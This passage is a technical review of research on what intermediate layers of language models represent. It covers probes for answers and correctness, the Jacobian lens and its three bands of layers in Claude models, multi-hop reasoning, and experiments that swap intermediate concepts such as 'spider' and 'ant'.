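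The probes were trained on hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, taken just before the model would answer, to predict which answer option was correct. On the two knowledge tasks, BioMixQA (biomedicine) and SciQ (school science), accuracy rose through the middle and late layers of all three models. On the two reasoning tasks, LogiQA and MathQA, accuracy in Llama and OLMo stayed close to the baseline of always guessing the most common letter. Their best scores were between 29% and 34%, compared with a baseline of 24% or 28%. In Qwen, accuracy on the reasoning tasks began rising around layer 20 of 28 and reached 46% on LogiQA and 35% on MathQA.

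The two kinds of task differ in degree. For both, the probes that could predict the answer did so from the middle-to-late layers. The groups are also not cleanly separated. In Qwen, the probe beat the baseline by 69 points on SciQ but by only 22 on BioMixQA, barely more than the 18 points on LogiQA.

The results on reasoning are probably weak because the model has not worked out the answer yet. Under ordinary prompting, Qwen2.5-7B answered 38.6% of the MathQA questions correctly, and 83.3% when told to reason step by step. On SciQ, the same instruction made no real difference (94.7% and 94.4%). If the model needs written steps to find an answer, its hidden states before the first step contain little for a probe to detect at any layer. BioMixQA fits this explanation too, since Qwen got only about 40% of those questions right with either prompt.

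Wang, Wang and colleagues had used different prompt templates for the two groups of tasks, so they reran all four tasks with both templates. The knowledge tasks still came out ahead. They also measured the entropy of Qwen's attention as it wrote its answers. On SciQ, MathQA and LogiQA, entropy fluctuated more in wrong answers than in right ones at both layer 3 and layer 22, so this sign of error is not confined to one depth either. The researchers did not patch or remove anything, and they describe all of these results as associations.

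### Middle layers as representations of a text

Many applications use a hidden state as a summary of a whole text, for instance to find similar documents. Developers conventionally took it from the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer on 32 tasks from MTEB, a benchmark that includes classification, clustering and reranking. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. This held for Pythia-410M, BERT, and Mamba-370M, which has no attention.

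This is probably the best evidence from probing that meaning is in the middle layers. Later work has confirmed that the last layer is rarely the best, but it suggests that the middle layers have a smaller advantage and that the location of the best layer is less certain. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes for 24 classification tasks in 31 languages on nine models. They averaged the vectors of all tokens in a text and probed eight points in each layer, the last of which is the residual stream as it leaves the layer. The best combination of layer and point was at 50% to 70% depth, averaging 60%. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Its last column is for probes on the rescaled copy of the residual stream that enters the feed-forward part.

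| Model | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, 60% depth | Rescaled copy, 60% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 |

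Training the classifier at 60% depth instead of on the last layer gains about half a point on average, though Llama 3 1B loses 1.1 points. Using a rescaled copy of the residual stream raises the gain to 2.4 points. The copy contains almost the same information as the original, so much of the improvement must come from a format that suits the classifier. The differences between layers are also small enough that the exact position of a peak is unreliable.

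The best layer for a classifier can also depend on how researchers combine a text's token vectors into one. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested 25 mostly small models on 13 datasets. When they averaged the token vectors, the best layer was in the early third in 61% of runs. When they instead used the special token that BERT-style models place at the start of a text to represent all of it, the best layer was in the late third in 67% of runs.

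Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, disagree with Skean's account more directly. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, scores on MTEB classification, retrieval and similarity tasks rose at first, fell at 40% to 60% depth and recovered near the top. The best scores typically came from the last few layers, though often not the very last one. Clustering and reranking scores did not dip in this way.

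They also tested whether hidden states reflect meaning or wording. Each test used a sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reused the sentence's words but meant something else. A layer passed if its vectors for the sentence and paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor's. With averaged vectors, the pass rate again often dipped in the middle layers. Probes for the identity of the input token also did worst across roughly the middle half of the model. So the middle layers of these models had lost some information about wording without yet representing meaning better.

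Skean and colleagues linked the quality of middle-layer representations to compression, where the token vectors of a text vary along fewer directions. Rizwan and colleagues found the same compression, but the best representations came after it, as the vectors spread out again. Compression is not a very reliable sign of quality, because a single very large first-token vector can make the vectors appear compressed.

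### Why accuracy can peak and then fall

Accuracy may fall in the last layers because the model is trained to predict the next word. For example, "The film was wonderful. It was directed" and the same text with "dreadful" instead of "wonderful" are both followed by "by". In a middle layer, the hidden state at "directed" may carry the reviewer's opinion, because later tokens can still use it through attention. After the last layer, only the unembedding uses that state, to give "by" a high score. Training therefore doesn't reward the last layers for preserving the opinion. They may erase it, or add so much information about the next word that a simple probe trained on limited data can no longer detect it.

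The periodic-table probes showed this on a small scale. When prompts asked only for an element's atomic number, its group became harder to read in the late layers. Researchers can test the explanation in image models by changing the training. Odonnat and colleagues probed an image model on images unlike those it had learned from, and the intermediate layers gave the highest accuracy. After they trained the model further on the new task, accuracy rose with depth all the way to the last layer.

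Results from models trained on other objectives roughly fit this explanation. Of the five image models that Skean and colleagues compared, only the one trained to predict the next image patch performed best at its middle layers. In Batra and colleagues' experiments, encoders trained to produce good sentence vectors did best at the last layer, provided the readout used a single token's hidden state. But next-token prediction can't fully explain the decline in late layers, because Odonnat and colleagues also found it on hand-drawn sketches in image models trained without that objective.

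### Reading whether an answer is correct

Several groups have tried to read something more useful from the hidden states, namely whether an answer is right. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used 50 questions with known answers. For each question $Q_i$, they subtracted the average hidden state after its $n_i$ wrong answers $W_{i1}, W_{i2}, \ldots$ from the one after the right answer $R_i$:

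$$d_i = h_\ell(Q_i, R_i) - \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} h_\ell(Q_i, W_{ij})$$

The method averages the $d_i$ to get a direction, then selects the new answer that lies furthest along it. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the best layer was 56% to 70% of the way through the model.

The search behind that range covered only nominal depths from 60% to 90%, so an earlier layer might have done as well. The 56% figure is layer 9 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B, the shallowest layer tried. The choice of layer also depended on a small validation set. In the full sweep for Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was 53.2% at layer 12 (75% depth) and 44.2% at layer 9. Among the smaller models, only Qwen2.5-1.5B had a clear peak, with 60.6% at 70% depth and 53.0% at both 60% and 75%.

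The method beat the models' own probabilities by 10 to 32 points on science questions from ARC-Challenge, and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. But this baseline was weak because it scored each answer by the probability of its text after the question, without listing the options together in the prompt. The gains therefore do not show that the hidden states contain information the model would fail to use if the prompt listed all the options.

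The direction also does not seem to represent correctness in general. Directions from ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and a biology test were close to perpendicular to each other in most models. The ARC direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a plausible ending. When Armstrong and colleagues used it to choose among answers the model had written freely, it did slightly worse than taking the model's first choice.

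### Information the model does not use

The main objection to probing is that a probe exploits anything that predicts the label, whether or not the model uses it. For example, a probe trained to predict whether answers are correct may have learned which questions are hard. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a hidden-state probe for correctness beat the best baseline built from prompt features by only 2.4 points, within the noise. On obscure questions it did 2.5 points worse. The paper contrasts correctness with refusal. Whether the model refuses depends on its own computation, so it must encode refusal somewhere, but whether an answer is true depends on the world, and the model need not represent that.

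A probe can also take a shortcut by relying on the model's confidence, which can be read from the output without a probe. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much hidden states improve on such output signals, using AUROC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On multiple-choice questions, the gain was 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a knowledge base, it was at most 0.004. The identifier alone gave a score of 0.98 for Qwen on that task, so a probe could do very well just by recognising the identifier.

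As a control for the probe itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving each word a random label and training the same kind of probe on those labels. If the probe learns these about as well as the real labels, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about what the hidden states encode. Results can also depend on the choice of text. According to Servedio and colleagues (2025), studies of truthfulness often use artificial statements, and their results may not carry over to text the model writes itself.

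These controls make it more credible that the information is in the hidden state, but a probe can pass them all while detecting information that the later layers don't use. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes, as Lei and Cooper did with the periodic table.

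## The Jacobian lens and three bands of layers in Claude models

The logit lens, unlike a probe, needs no labels or training, but it produces nonsense at layers whose format differs too much from the last layer's. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which corrects for this difference. They applied it to Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, and found that its readings change at about 38% and 92% of depth. Between those depths, the lens often shows words for what the model is working on, including some that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. This band covers most of the middle and last thirds of the model, so it does not fit a division into middle layers that integrate and late layers that reason.

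### Averaging the effect of a small change

Suppose someone adds a small vector $\delta$ to the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. The later layers pass the change on, and attention can carry it to later positions. To a first approximation, the final hidden state at a position $t' \ge t$ changes by

$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction is a matrix called a Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final state per unit of change in one number of the earlier state. The matrix differs between prompts, because the later layers respond to the same change differently in different contexts. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, and over all pairs of a source position and an equal or later target position:

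$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{(p,\,t,\,t')\,\in\,\mathcal{S}} J^{(p)}_{\ell,\,t\to t'}$$

Here $J^{(p)}_{\ell,\,t\to t'}$ is the Jacobian for sequence $p$ from position $t$ to position $t'$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all these combinations.

The Jacobian lens multiplies a hidden state by this average matrix, then applies the usual normalisation and the unembedding:

$$\mathrm{lens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

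Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The default lens for Sonnet 4.5 targets the penultimate layer because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

A model with two-dimensional hidden states and a vocabulary of two words shows what the matrix corrects. All the numbers are invented. Let the unembedding be the identity matrix, so that the first number in the final state is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "web". The Jacobians from layer 10 on two prompts, and their average, are

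$$J^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 1.4 \\ 0.9 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},\quad J^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.6 \\ 1.1 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix},\quad J_{10} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 1.0 \\ 1.0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

At layer 10, this model represents "spider" mainly in the second number of the hidden state, and the later layers move it to the first. For the hidden state $h = (1, 3)$, leaving out normalisation, the logit lens reads the two numbers as they are and gives "web" a probability of 88%. The Jacobian lens first computes $J_{10}h = (3.2,\ 1.0)$ and gives "spider" a probability of 90%. The effect in the bottom right entry of the matrices had opposite signs on the two prompts, so averaging removes it.

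Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a lens vector, the direction at layer $\ell$ that on average promotes one token. In the example, the lens vector for "spider" is $(0.2,\ 1.0)$, while the logit lens uses $(1,\ 0)$. Shafran and Geva's formula for the effect of steering contains the same kind of matrix, but computed for a single context rather than averaged. A lens vector may therefore have little effect on a particular prompt even if it works well on average.

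### Compared with the logit lens and the tuned lens

*J-Space* (2026), an introduction to the method, illustrates the correction with a small test on Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 (62% depth) and ranked first from layer 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26 (76%).

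The tuned lens also uses a matrix for each layer, but fits it to a decoding objective, whereas the Jacobian lens derives its matrix from the model's own computation (*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, 2026). The difference matters a lot on questions with an unstated intermediate step. On a prompt with the intermediate "Mars" and the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but gave fragments such as "vah" before 58% depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth onwards, skipping the steps in between because it was trained to predict the final output.

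Gurnee and colleagues then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate words. The Jacobian lens ranked these words higher than the other two lenses did on every set, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. Removing its direction for the intermediate word also changed the output on two-hop questions about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. A Jacobian lens fitted on as few as ten prompts beat both alternatives. But the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the model.

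### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a mixture of enough lens vectors can rebuild almost any hidden state. Such a mixture would reveal little about what the state contains. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors, with no negative weights:

$$h_\ell \approx \sum_{i \in S} c_i\, v_{\ell,i}, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

Here $v_{\ell,i}$ is the lens vector for token $i$, and $k$ is usually at most 25. The J-space at layer $\ell$ is the set of all points that such mixtures can reach, and the J-space component of a hidden state is the nearest of these points. Despite its name, the J-space is not a linear space. Adding two mixtures of 25 vectors can produce one that needs 50 and so lies outside it. (The name has already acquired a second meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, uses it for the range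 of layers where the lens works best.)

The limit of 25 comes from a measurement by Gurnee and colleagues, who kept adding lens vectors to the mixture until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a vector from an equally large random set would. In the first third of the layers, they reached that point almost immediately. From about 38% depth, they reached it after a median of around 25 vectors. Even then, the lens vectors explained at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states beyond what random directions explained.

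The rest of the hidden state seems to contain much of the model's grammar and bookkeeping. Gurnee and colleagues checked this with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's hidden states. Excluding directions that merely trigger the next token, at most about 15% lined up with a few lens vectors. Typical directions outside the J-space stood for things like the loop variable in code or the first digit of a page range. Bands of layers defined by the J-space therefore describe only a small part of the hidden state. That part matters more than its size suggests, because swapping or removing its contents changes the model's answers to multi-step questions.

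The contents also vary between layers. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, about six of the words read so far were present somewhere between 38% and 92% depth at any one time, but only one or two were present in a single layer. A reading from one layer can therefore easily miss a word that is present in another.

### Two borders and the measures behind them

Gurnee and colleagues call the layers before 38% depth sensory, those from 38% to 92% the workspace, and the remaining few motor. The word "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in the human brain, but they take no position on whether the models have subjective experience. They measured 25 evenly spaced layers, numbered from 0 to 100, so the borders are precise to about four percentage points at best.

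The first measure compares the lens vectors of different layers. For each layer, let $K_\ell$ be the matrix of similarities between all pairs of lens vectors, after centring. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two such matrices:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(\ell, m) = \frac{\langle K_\ell, K_m\rangle}{\lVert K_\ell\rVert\,\lVert K_m\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The score is high if tokens have similar relations to each other in both layers, for instance if the vector for "Paris" is close to the one for "Rome" and far from the one for "seven" in each. The score can be high even if a token's vectors point in entirely different directions in the two layers. In Claude, the scores form an early block covering roughly the first third of the layers, a long middle block and a small late one.

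The other measures are statistics for each layer:

- *Next-token accuracy* is how often the top lens tokens include the token that the model itself ranks first.
- *Peakedness* is the excess kurtosis of the lens scores $s$ over the vocabulary, $\mathbb{E}[(s-\bar s)^4]/\sigma^4 - 3$, where $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. It is zero for scores with a normal distribution. If one token in a hundred scores 10 and the others score 0, it is 95.
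- *Persistence* is how often the same token stays at the top of the reading at nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions.
- *Dimensionality* is the share of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture a given part of the variance among the lens vectors.

| Measure | Sensory, 0–38% | Workspace, 38–92% | Motor, 92–100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy | near zero | rises slowly | jumps |
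| Peakedness | near zero for most of the band | high | falls |
| Persistence | near chance | highest | falls towards chance |
| Dimensionality | low | high | somewhat higher still |

These measures all depend on the same matrices $J_\ell$, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be. If the lens fails to read the early layers, every measure will show a border at the depth where it starts to work. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) also reports that, in Qwen3-14B and other open models, lens directions favour features that stay coherent across tokens and contexts. Some of the persistence in the middle band may therefore come from the choice of lens, but this bias alone would not explain why persistence is so low in the early layers.

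As $\ell$ approaches the last layer, $J_\ell$ approaches the identity matrix and the lens becomes the model's own output, so next-token accuracy must end up high. This explains part of the late border, but not why accuracy in Claude rises mostly in the last few layers instead of evenly. Some next-token predictions also appear in the middle band. Gurnee and colleagues say they placed the late border after looking at the statistics and have no principled definition that separates workspace content from motor content. They add that the change between blocks is more gradual in some models, and that measuring only some of the layers makes it look sharper than it is.

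None of these measures has a border near 67% depth, where the middle third ends and the late third begins. The workspace band spans that point, with about 29 percentage points of depth in the middle third and 25 in the late third. The nearest thing to a change within the band comes at about 62% depth, where the logit lens starts to find useful intermediate words. This may only mean that the format is closer to the output format by then. The results support separating the last few layers from the rest of the late third, whereas *CogSteer* treats the whole late third as one group.

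### Connections to other layers and tokens

If many parts of a model use J-space content, its weights should respond more strongly to lens vectors than to other directions. Gurnee and colleagues fed single lens vectors and random directions into the next layer's feed-forward part and compared the sizes of the outputs. The ratio was close to 1 before the workspace band, rose to about 10 within it and fell in the final layers. The ratio stayed close to 1 at every depth for the directions that individual neurons write to.

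Gurnee and colleagues also looked for attention heads that carry J-space content from one token to another. A suitable head amplifies lens vectors strongly and copies each of them without turning it into the vector for another token. The top 1% of heads by these criteria were concentrated in the first half of the workspace band, roughly from 38% to 65% depth, which is almost exactly the middle third of the model. This is weak evidence that the middle layers integrate information across tokens, because the search covered only the workspace layers and could not have found any heads in the early layers. The researchers also suggest an explanation unrelated to integration. The lens vectors occupy fewer dimensions in the first half of the band, so a single head can carry a larger share of them.

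Switching these heads off changed the lens tokens at later positions. In the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 lens tokens remained, compared with 86% after switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers. The most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. So these heads affect the J-space much more than they affect ordinary text prediction.

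### Blending two countries

One experiment tests the border at 38% without relying on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of the embeddings of two countries, $A$ and $B$:

$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\, e_A$$

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in each. At every layer, they measured how far the hidden state at the blended token had moved from its value for pure $B$ towards its value for pure $A$:

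$$s_\ell(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h_\ell(\alpha)-h_\ell(0)\big)\cdot\big(h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\big)}{\lVert h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\rVert^2}$$

This share is 0 for pure $B$ and 1 for pure $A$. If a layer passes the mixture on unchanged, an input with 30% of country $A$ gives a share of about 0.3. If the model has resolved the mixture into one country, the share is close to 0 or 1.

In the early layers, the share rose smoothly with $\alpha$. From about 38% depth, it stayed near one end of its range until $\alpha$ reached a threshold, then switched sharply to the other, which means the hidden state had become close to all-or-none. The formula doesn't use the Jacobian lens, so the border cannot just be an artifact of $J_\ell$.

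But the change begins before 38% depth. Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much $\alpha$ has to increase for the share to go from 10% to 90%. A layer that passes the mixture on unchanged would need an increase of 0.8. The measured increase fell steeply between about 21% and 42% depth, so much of the sharpening happens inside the sensory band. The sharpening was slightly faster along the J-space component than in the rest of the hidden state.

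The most ambiguous inputs settled even later. For each pair of countries, the researchers chose the mixture that favoured neither country on average, then looked at individual sentences. In early layers, most shares were near 0.5. About halfway through the model, the J-space component had settled on one country in most sentences, while much of the rest of the hidden state was still in between. Both had settled by the middle of the workspace band.

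An early lookup of facts could produce a similar effect. In Pythia, feed-forward parts retrieve an athlete's sport within the first quarter of the layers. If early layers in Claude retrieve facts about countries in the same way, they have learned to respond to real countries, so a blend of countries might activate the facts for only one. The lookup would then make the hidden state all-or-none, whether or not the content enters a shared workspace. The experiment shows that the model settles on one reading over these layers, but does not establish why.

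### What the lens may miss in early layers

Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers lack content that the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails to read it. The blended inputs suggest that the early band has at least some such content. The name of a single unblended country in the gap began to appear in the lens after only a few layers, while blends took until about 38% of the way through the model.

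The Pythia result is another reason for caution, because the sport was readable well before the depth at which the lens becomes useful in Claude. The models are different, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But a fact can evidently be present early in a form that a later attention head can use, even if it has no consistent direct effect on the output.

Averaging could hide such content. If adding a direction makes a word more likely on half of all prompts and less likely on the other half, the average effect is zero, as in the corner of the two-dimensional example. This problem is more likely in early layers because more computation lies between them and the output.

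Up to 33% depth in Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses all give largely meaningless readings that disagree with one another. The tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens there, but almost entirely because it adds the same vector whatever the input. Because all three lenses translate a hidden state into the output vocabulary, their failure shows that early layers use a different format. It is much weaker evidence that those layers contain nothing of interest.

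At least some of the noise in the lens's readings comes from how the lens is computed, since changing the computation can improve them. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of fitted lenses for Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek models, includes a version with modified gradient rules whose main measured advantage is cleaner readings in early layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the lens's bias and proposes a correction that helped it read out the right intermediate concepts.

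Another limit is that each lens vector stands for one token in the vocabulary. In Gurnee and colleagues' examples, "photosynthesis" appears as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black", so the reader has to fill in the rest of the word. A name like "Michael Jordan" has no lens vector of its own, even if an early layer has already combined its parts.

To get around this, they built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the hidden states at the end of passages that the word would naturally complete, and corrected for how hidden states vary in general. On two-hop questions, this lens found intermediate words of one to four tokens about equally well, while the Jacobian lens did much worse on longer words. But the template lens sometimes gave the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does, so its early readings may be predictions of the output and don't establish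 what the early layers contain.

The best evidence for the border that doesn't rely on the lens or blended inputs comes from the model's weights. At the start of the workspace band, the directions that feed-forward neurons write to connect more strongly than usual to the next layer's attention weights. The increase is moderate and soon disappears. It suggests that something changes in the model near 38% depth, but doesn't indicate whether the layers before it share a role.

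### The bands in open models

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a short summary of the research, came with open code for fitting the lens. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page has fitted lenses for 36 models, the largest of which is Llama 70B, so other researchers can look for the bands in models besides Claude.

The broad pattern has reappeared in other tests, although these mostly repeat the comparison of lens vectors. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted lenses for Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes images as well as text, and compared its layers with CKA. A lens fitted on a single prompt showed a distinction between early and late layers, and the result with 100 prompts closely resembled the result with 1,000. The distinction is therefore unlikely to be due to too little data, but using more prompts cannot reveal a fault that all lenses of this kind share.

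Gemma-4-31B, a larger model from Google, also has an early block, a middle block and a very short final one, with the first border at layer 25. But whether these blocks appear depends on how one measures influence. The lens matrix $J_\ell$ maps to the final hidden state, before the last normalisation multiplies each dimension by a learned factor. These factors shrink some dimensions about 30 times more than others. A CKA comparison that leaves them out makes a few directions look highly influential, although steering along them does very little. Including the factors, or just dropping the eight most extreme dimensions, restores the three blocks.

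Even then, the high similarity between Gemma's early layers seems to be an artifact of CKA, which counts every token in the vocabulary equally. The main directions in these layers each slightly raise the scores of a huge number of tokens, many of which hardly ever occur in text. These directions make the layers look alike under CKA, but they matter much less in a measure that gives more weight to tokens the model is likely to produce. If the same is true of Claude, its sensory band may be a collection of layers with different roles that happen to come before the workspace. The Gemma analysis is preliminary, and repeating it on Claude would require access to the model's weights.

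## Unspoken reasoning steps and what fails when they are removed

A model that answers a two-hop question with a single name never writes down the intermediate fact, so it has to work that fact out within its layers. The prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" leads to Yoko Ono through John Lennon, whom it doesn't mention. Experiments on two-hop questions place the final lookup lower in the model than *CogSteer* would suggest. *CogSteer* proposes that late layers do most of the reasoning, in which case at least that lookup should take place near the top. Mental arithmetic in a Claude model, however, does run well into the last third of the layers.

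### A second lookup that comes too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-hop questions and tested six Llama and Pythia models on samples of them. They removed questions that a model could answer with part of the wording missing, because a model that completes "The spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono" may only be producing the name of a famous wife. They then compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it gave both facts correctly when asked for each separately.

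To find out when each person appears, they used Patchscopes, a form of activation patching that copies a hidden state into a different prompt. That prompt briefly describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and ends with a placeholder, which the copied state replaces. If the model goes on to describe John Lennon, the copied state contained at least enough information for the remaining layers to identify him.

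For questions the models got right, the table gives the average depth at which the intermediate entity first appeared at the end of its description (at "Imagine") and the average depth at which the answer first appeared at the last token. The last two columns cover the questions they got wrong.

| Model | Intermediate entity appears | Answer appears | Failures repaired at "Imagine" | Failures repaired at last token |
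|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28% depth | 51% depth | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 19% | 42% | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 42% | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34% | 38% | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 17% | 44% | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 14% | 38% | 63% | 62% |

In all six models, the answer first appeared, on average, in the middle third of the layers, although Biran and colleagues say the second lookup happens in the later layers. The attention and feed-forward parts began to promote the predicted word only at 62% to 87% depth. As with one-step recall, the model seems to retrieve the answer well before it starts to promote it as the output.

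The researchers made the repairs using back-patching. They save a hidden state at one layer, run the same prompt again, and insert the state at the same token position in an earlier layer. Suppose a model doesn't identify Lennon until layer 20, but the layers that could supply his wife's name are 10 to 15. Inserting the layer 20 state at layer 8 gives those layers a state that already represents Lennon, so they can now retrieve her name.

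At least one back-patch produced the right answer for between 32% and 66% of the failed questions. This suggests that the models often had the second fact but needed it only after the layers that could retrieve it had already run. It also suggests that late layers are not the main store of facts, because a late second lookup would do little harm if they were.

The repair rates are an upper limit, though. A question counts as repaired if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs in which the state moves to an earlier layer. Trying the same number of unrelated changes would show how many repairs come from the number of attempts alone. The evidence on timing is mixed. In four of the six models, the intermediate entity appeared later in failed questions than in successful ones (layer 11.9 against 8.9 in Llama 3 8B), but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

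*Back Attention* (2025) builds a permanent version of this shortcut into models by letting lower layers attend to hidden states from higher layers at other positions. This improved the accuracy of five models on five reasoning datasets, and a one-layer transformer with it performed as well as a two-layer one. However, the paper attributes many failures to the stage where the model extracts the requested attribute and competing answers have conflicting scores. A model can fail at this stage even if it has more layers than it needs.

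### Questions with more than two steps

In two-hop questions, it is fairly clear that the model looks up the intermediate entity before the final answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the intermediate entity already had a high probability by layer 5, at the word for the first relation. The probability of the final answer rose only above that layer, at the word for the second relation.

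When a question needs more steps, the final answer can appear in an earlier layer than the first intermediate entity. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. For two-hop questions in Llama, the intermediate entity first appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. For four-hop questions, the answer appeared at the last token at layer 4.2, while the first intermediate entity appeared at the subject at layer 5.6. A strict sequence of lookups can't produce this order, because it would need the intermediate entity before it could find the answer.

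Liu and colleagues propose that early feed-forward layers recall many loosely related facts at once and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. An answer that appears early would then be more like a guess than the result of reasoning. Such guesses are plausible because a question's wording alone can narrow down the answers. If it asks for the capital of some country, a large city is a reasonable guess before the model has identified the country. They found that the early signal influenced the answer more in weaker models and in questions with more hops. So an answer that is readable at 13% depth does not show that the model has finished reasoning by then.

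### Replacing the spider with an ant

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests whether changing an intermediate concept changes the model's answer. One prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At intermediate layers of Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

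The replacement exchanges the amounts of two lens vectors in the hidden state $h$. Let $V$ be the matrix with the vectors for "spider" and "ant" as its columns, and $V^{+}$ its pseudoinverse, which finds the mixture of the two that best matches $h$. With $\sigma$ for the operation that swaps two numbers, the new state is

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

In an invented example, the hidden state is $h = (3.3,\ 0.4,\ 5)$, the spider vector is $(1,\ 0,\ 0)$ and the ant vector is $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$. The state contains 3.0 times the spider vector and 0.5 times the ant vector. Swapping these amounts gives $h' = (2.3,\ 2.4,\ 5)$. The last number stays the same because neither vector uses it. Taking the dot product of $h$ with the ant vector would have given 2.3 for the original amount of ant instead of 0.5, because the two vectors are similar.

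Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap on 50 two-hop prompts, each time choosing a random replacement from the same category. The answer that fits the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

In tests over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5, swapping intermediate concepts such as "spider" and "ant" took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is good evidence that the model uses "spider" in a separate step before it settles on "8". It also counts against another explanation for why the swap works, which is that the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8", so exchanging it for "ant" might add some of the vector for "6". In that case, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

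Another test used vectors computed without the lens. For each intermediate concept, the researchers averaged hidden states over prompts that imply it in different ways, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split each vector into a mixture of 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The mixture accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values.

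So most of the difference between "spider" and "ant" in the hidden state has little effect on this kind of answer. This is partly expected, because lens vectors are constructed to be the directions that later layers pass on to the output. The result shows which part of the state is worth changing, but it doesn't show that the model reasons in English words.

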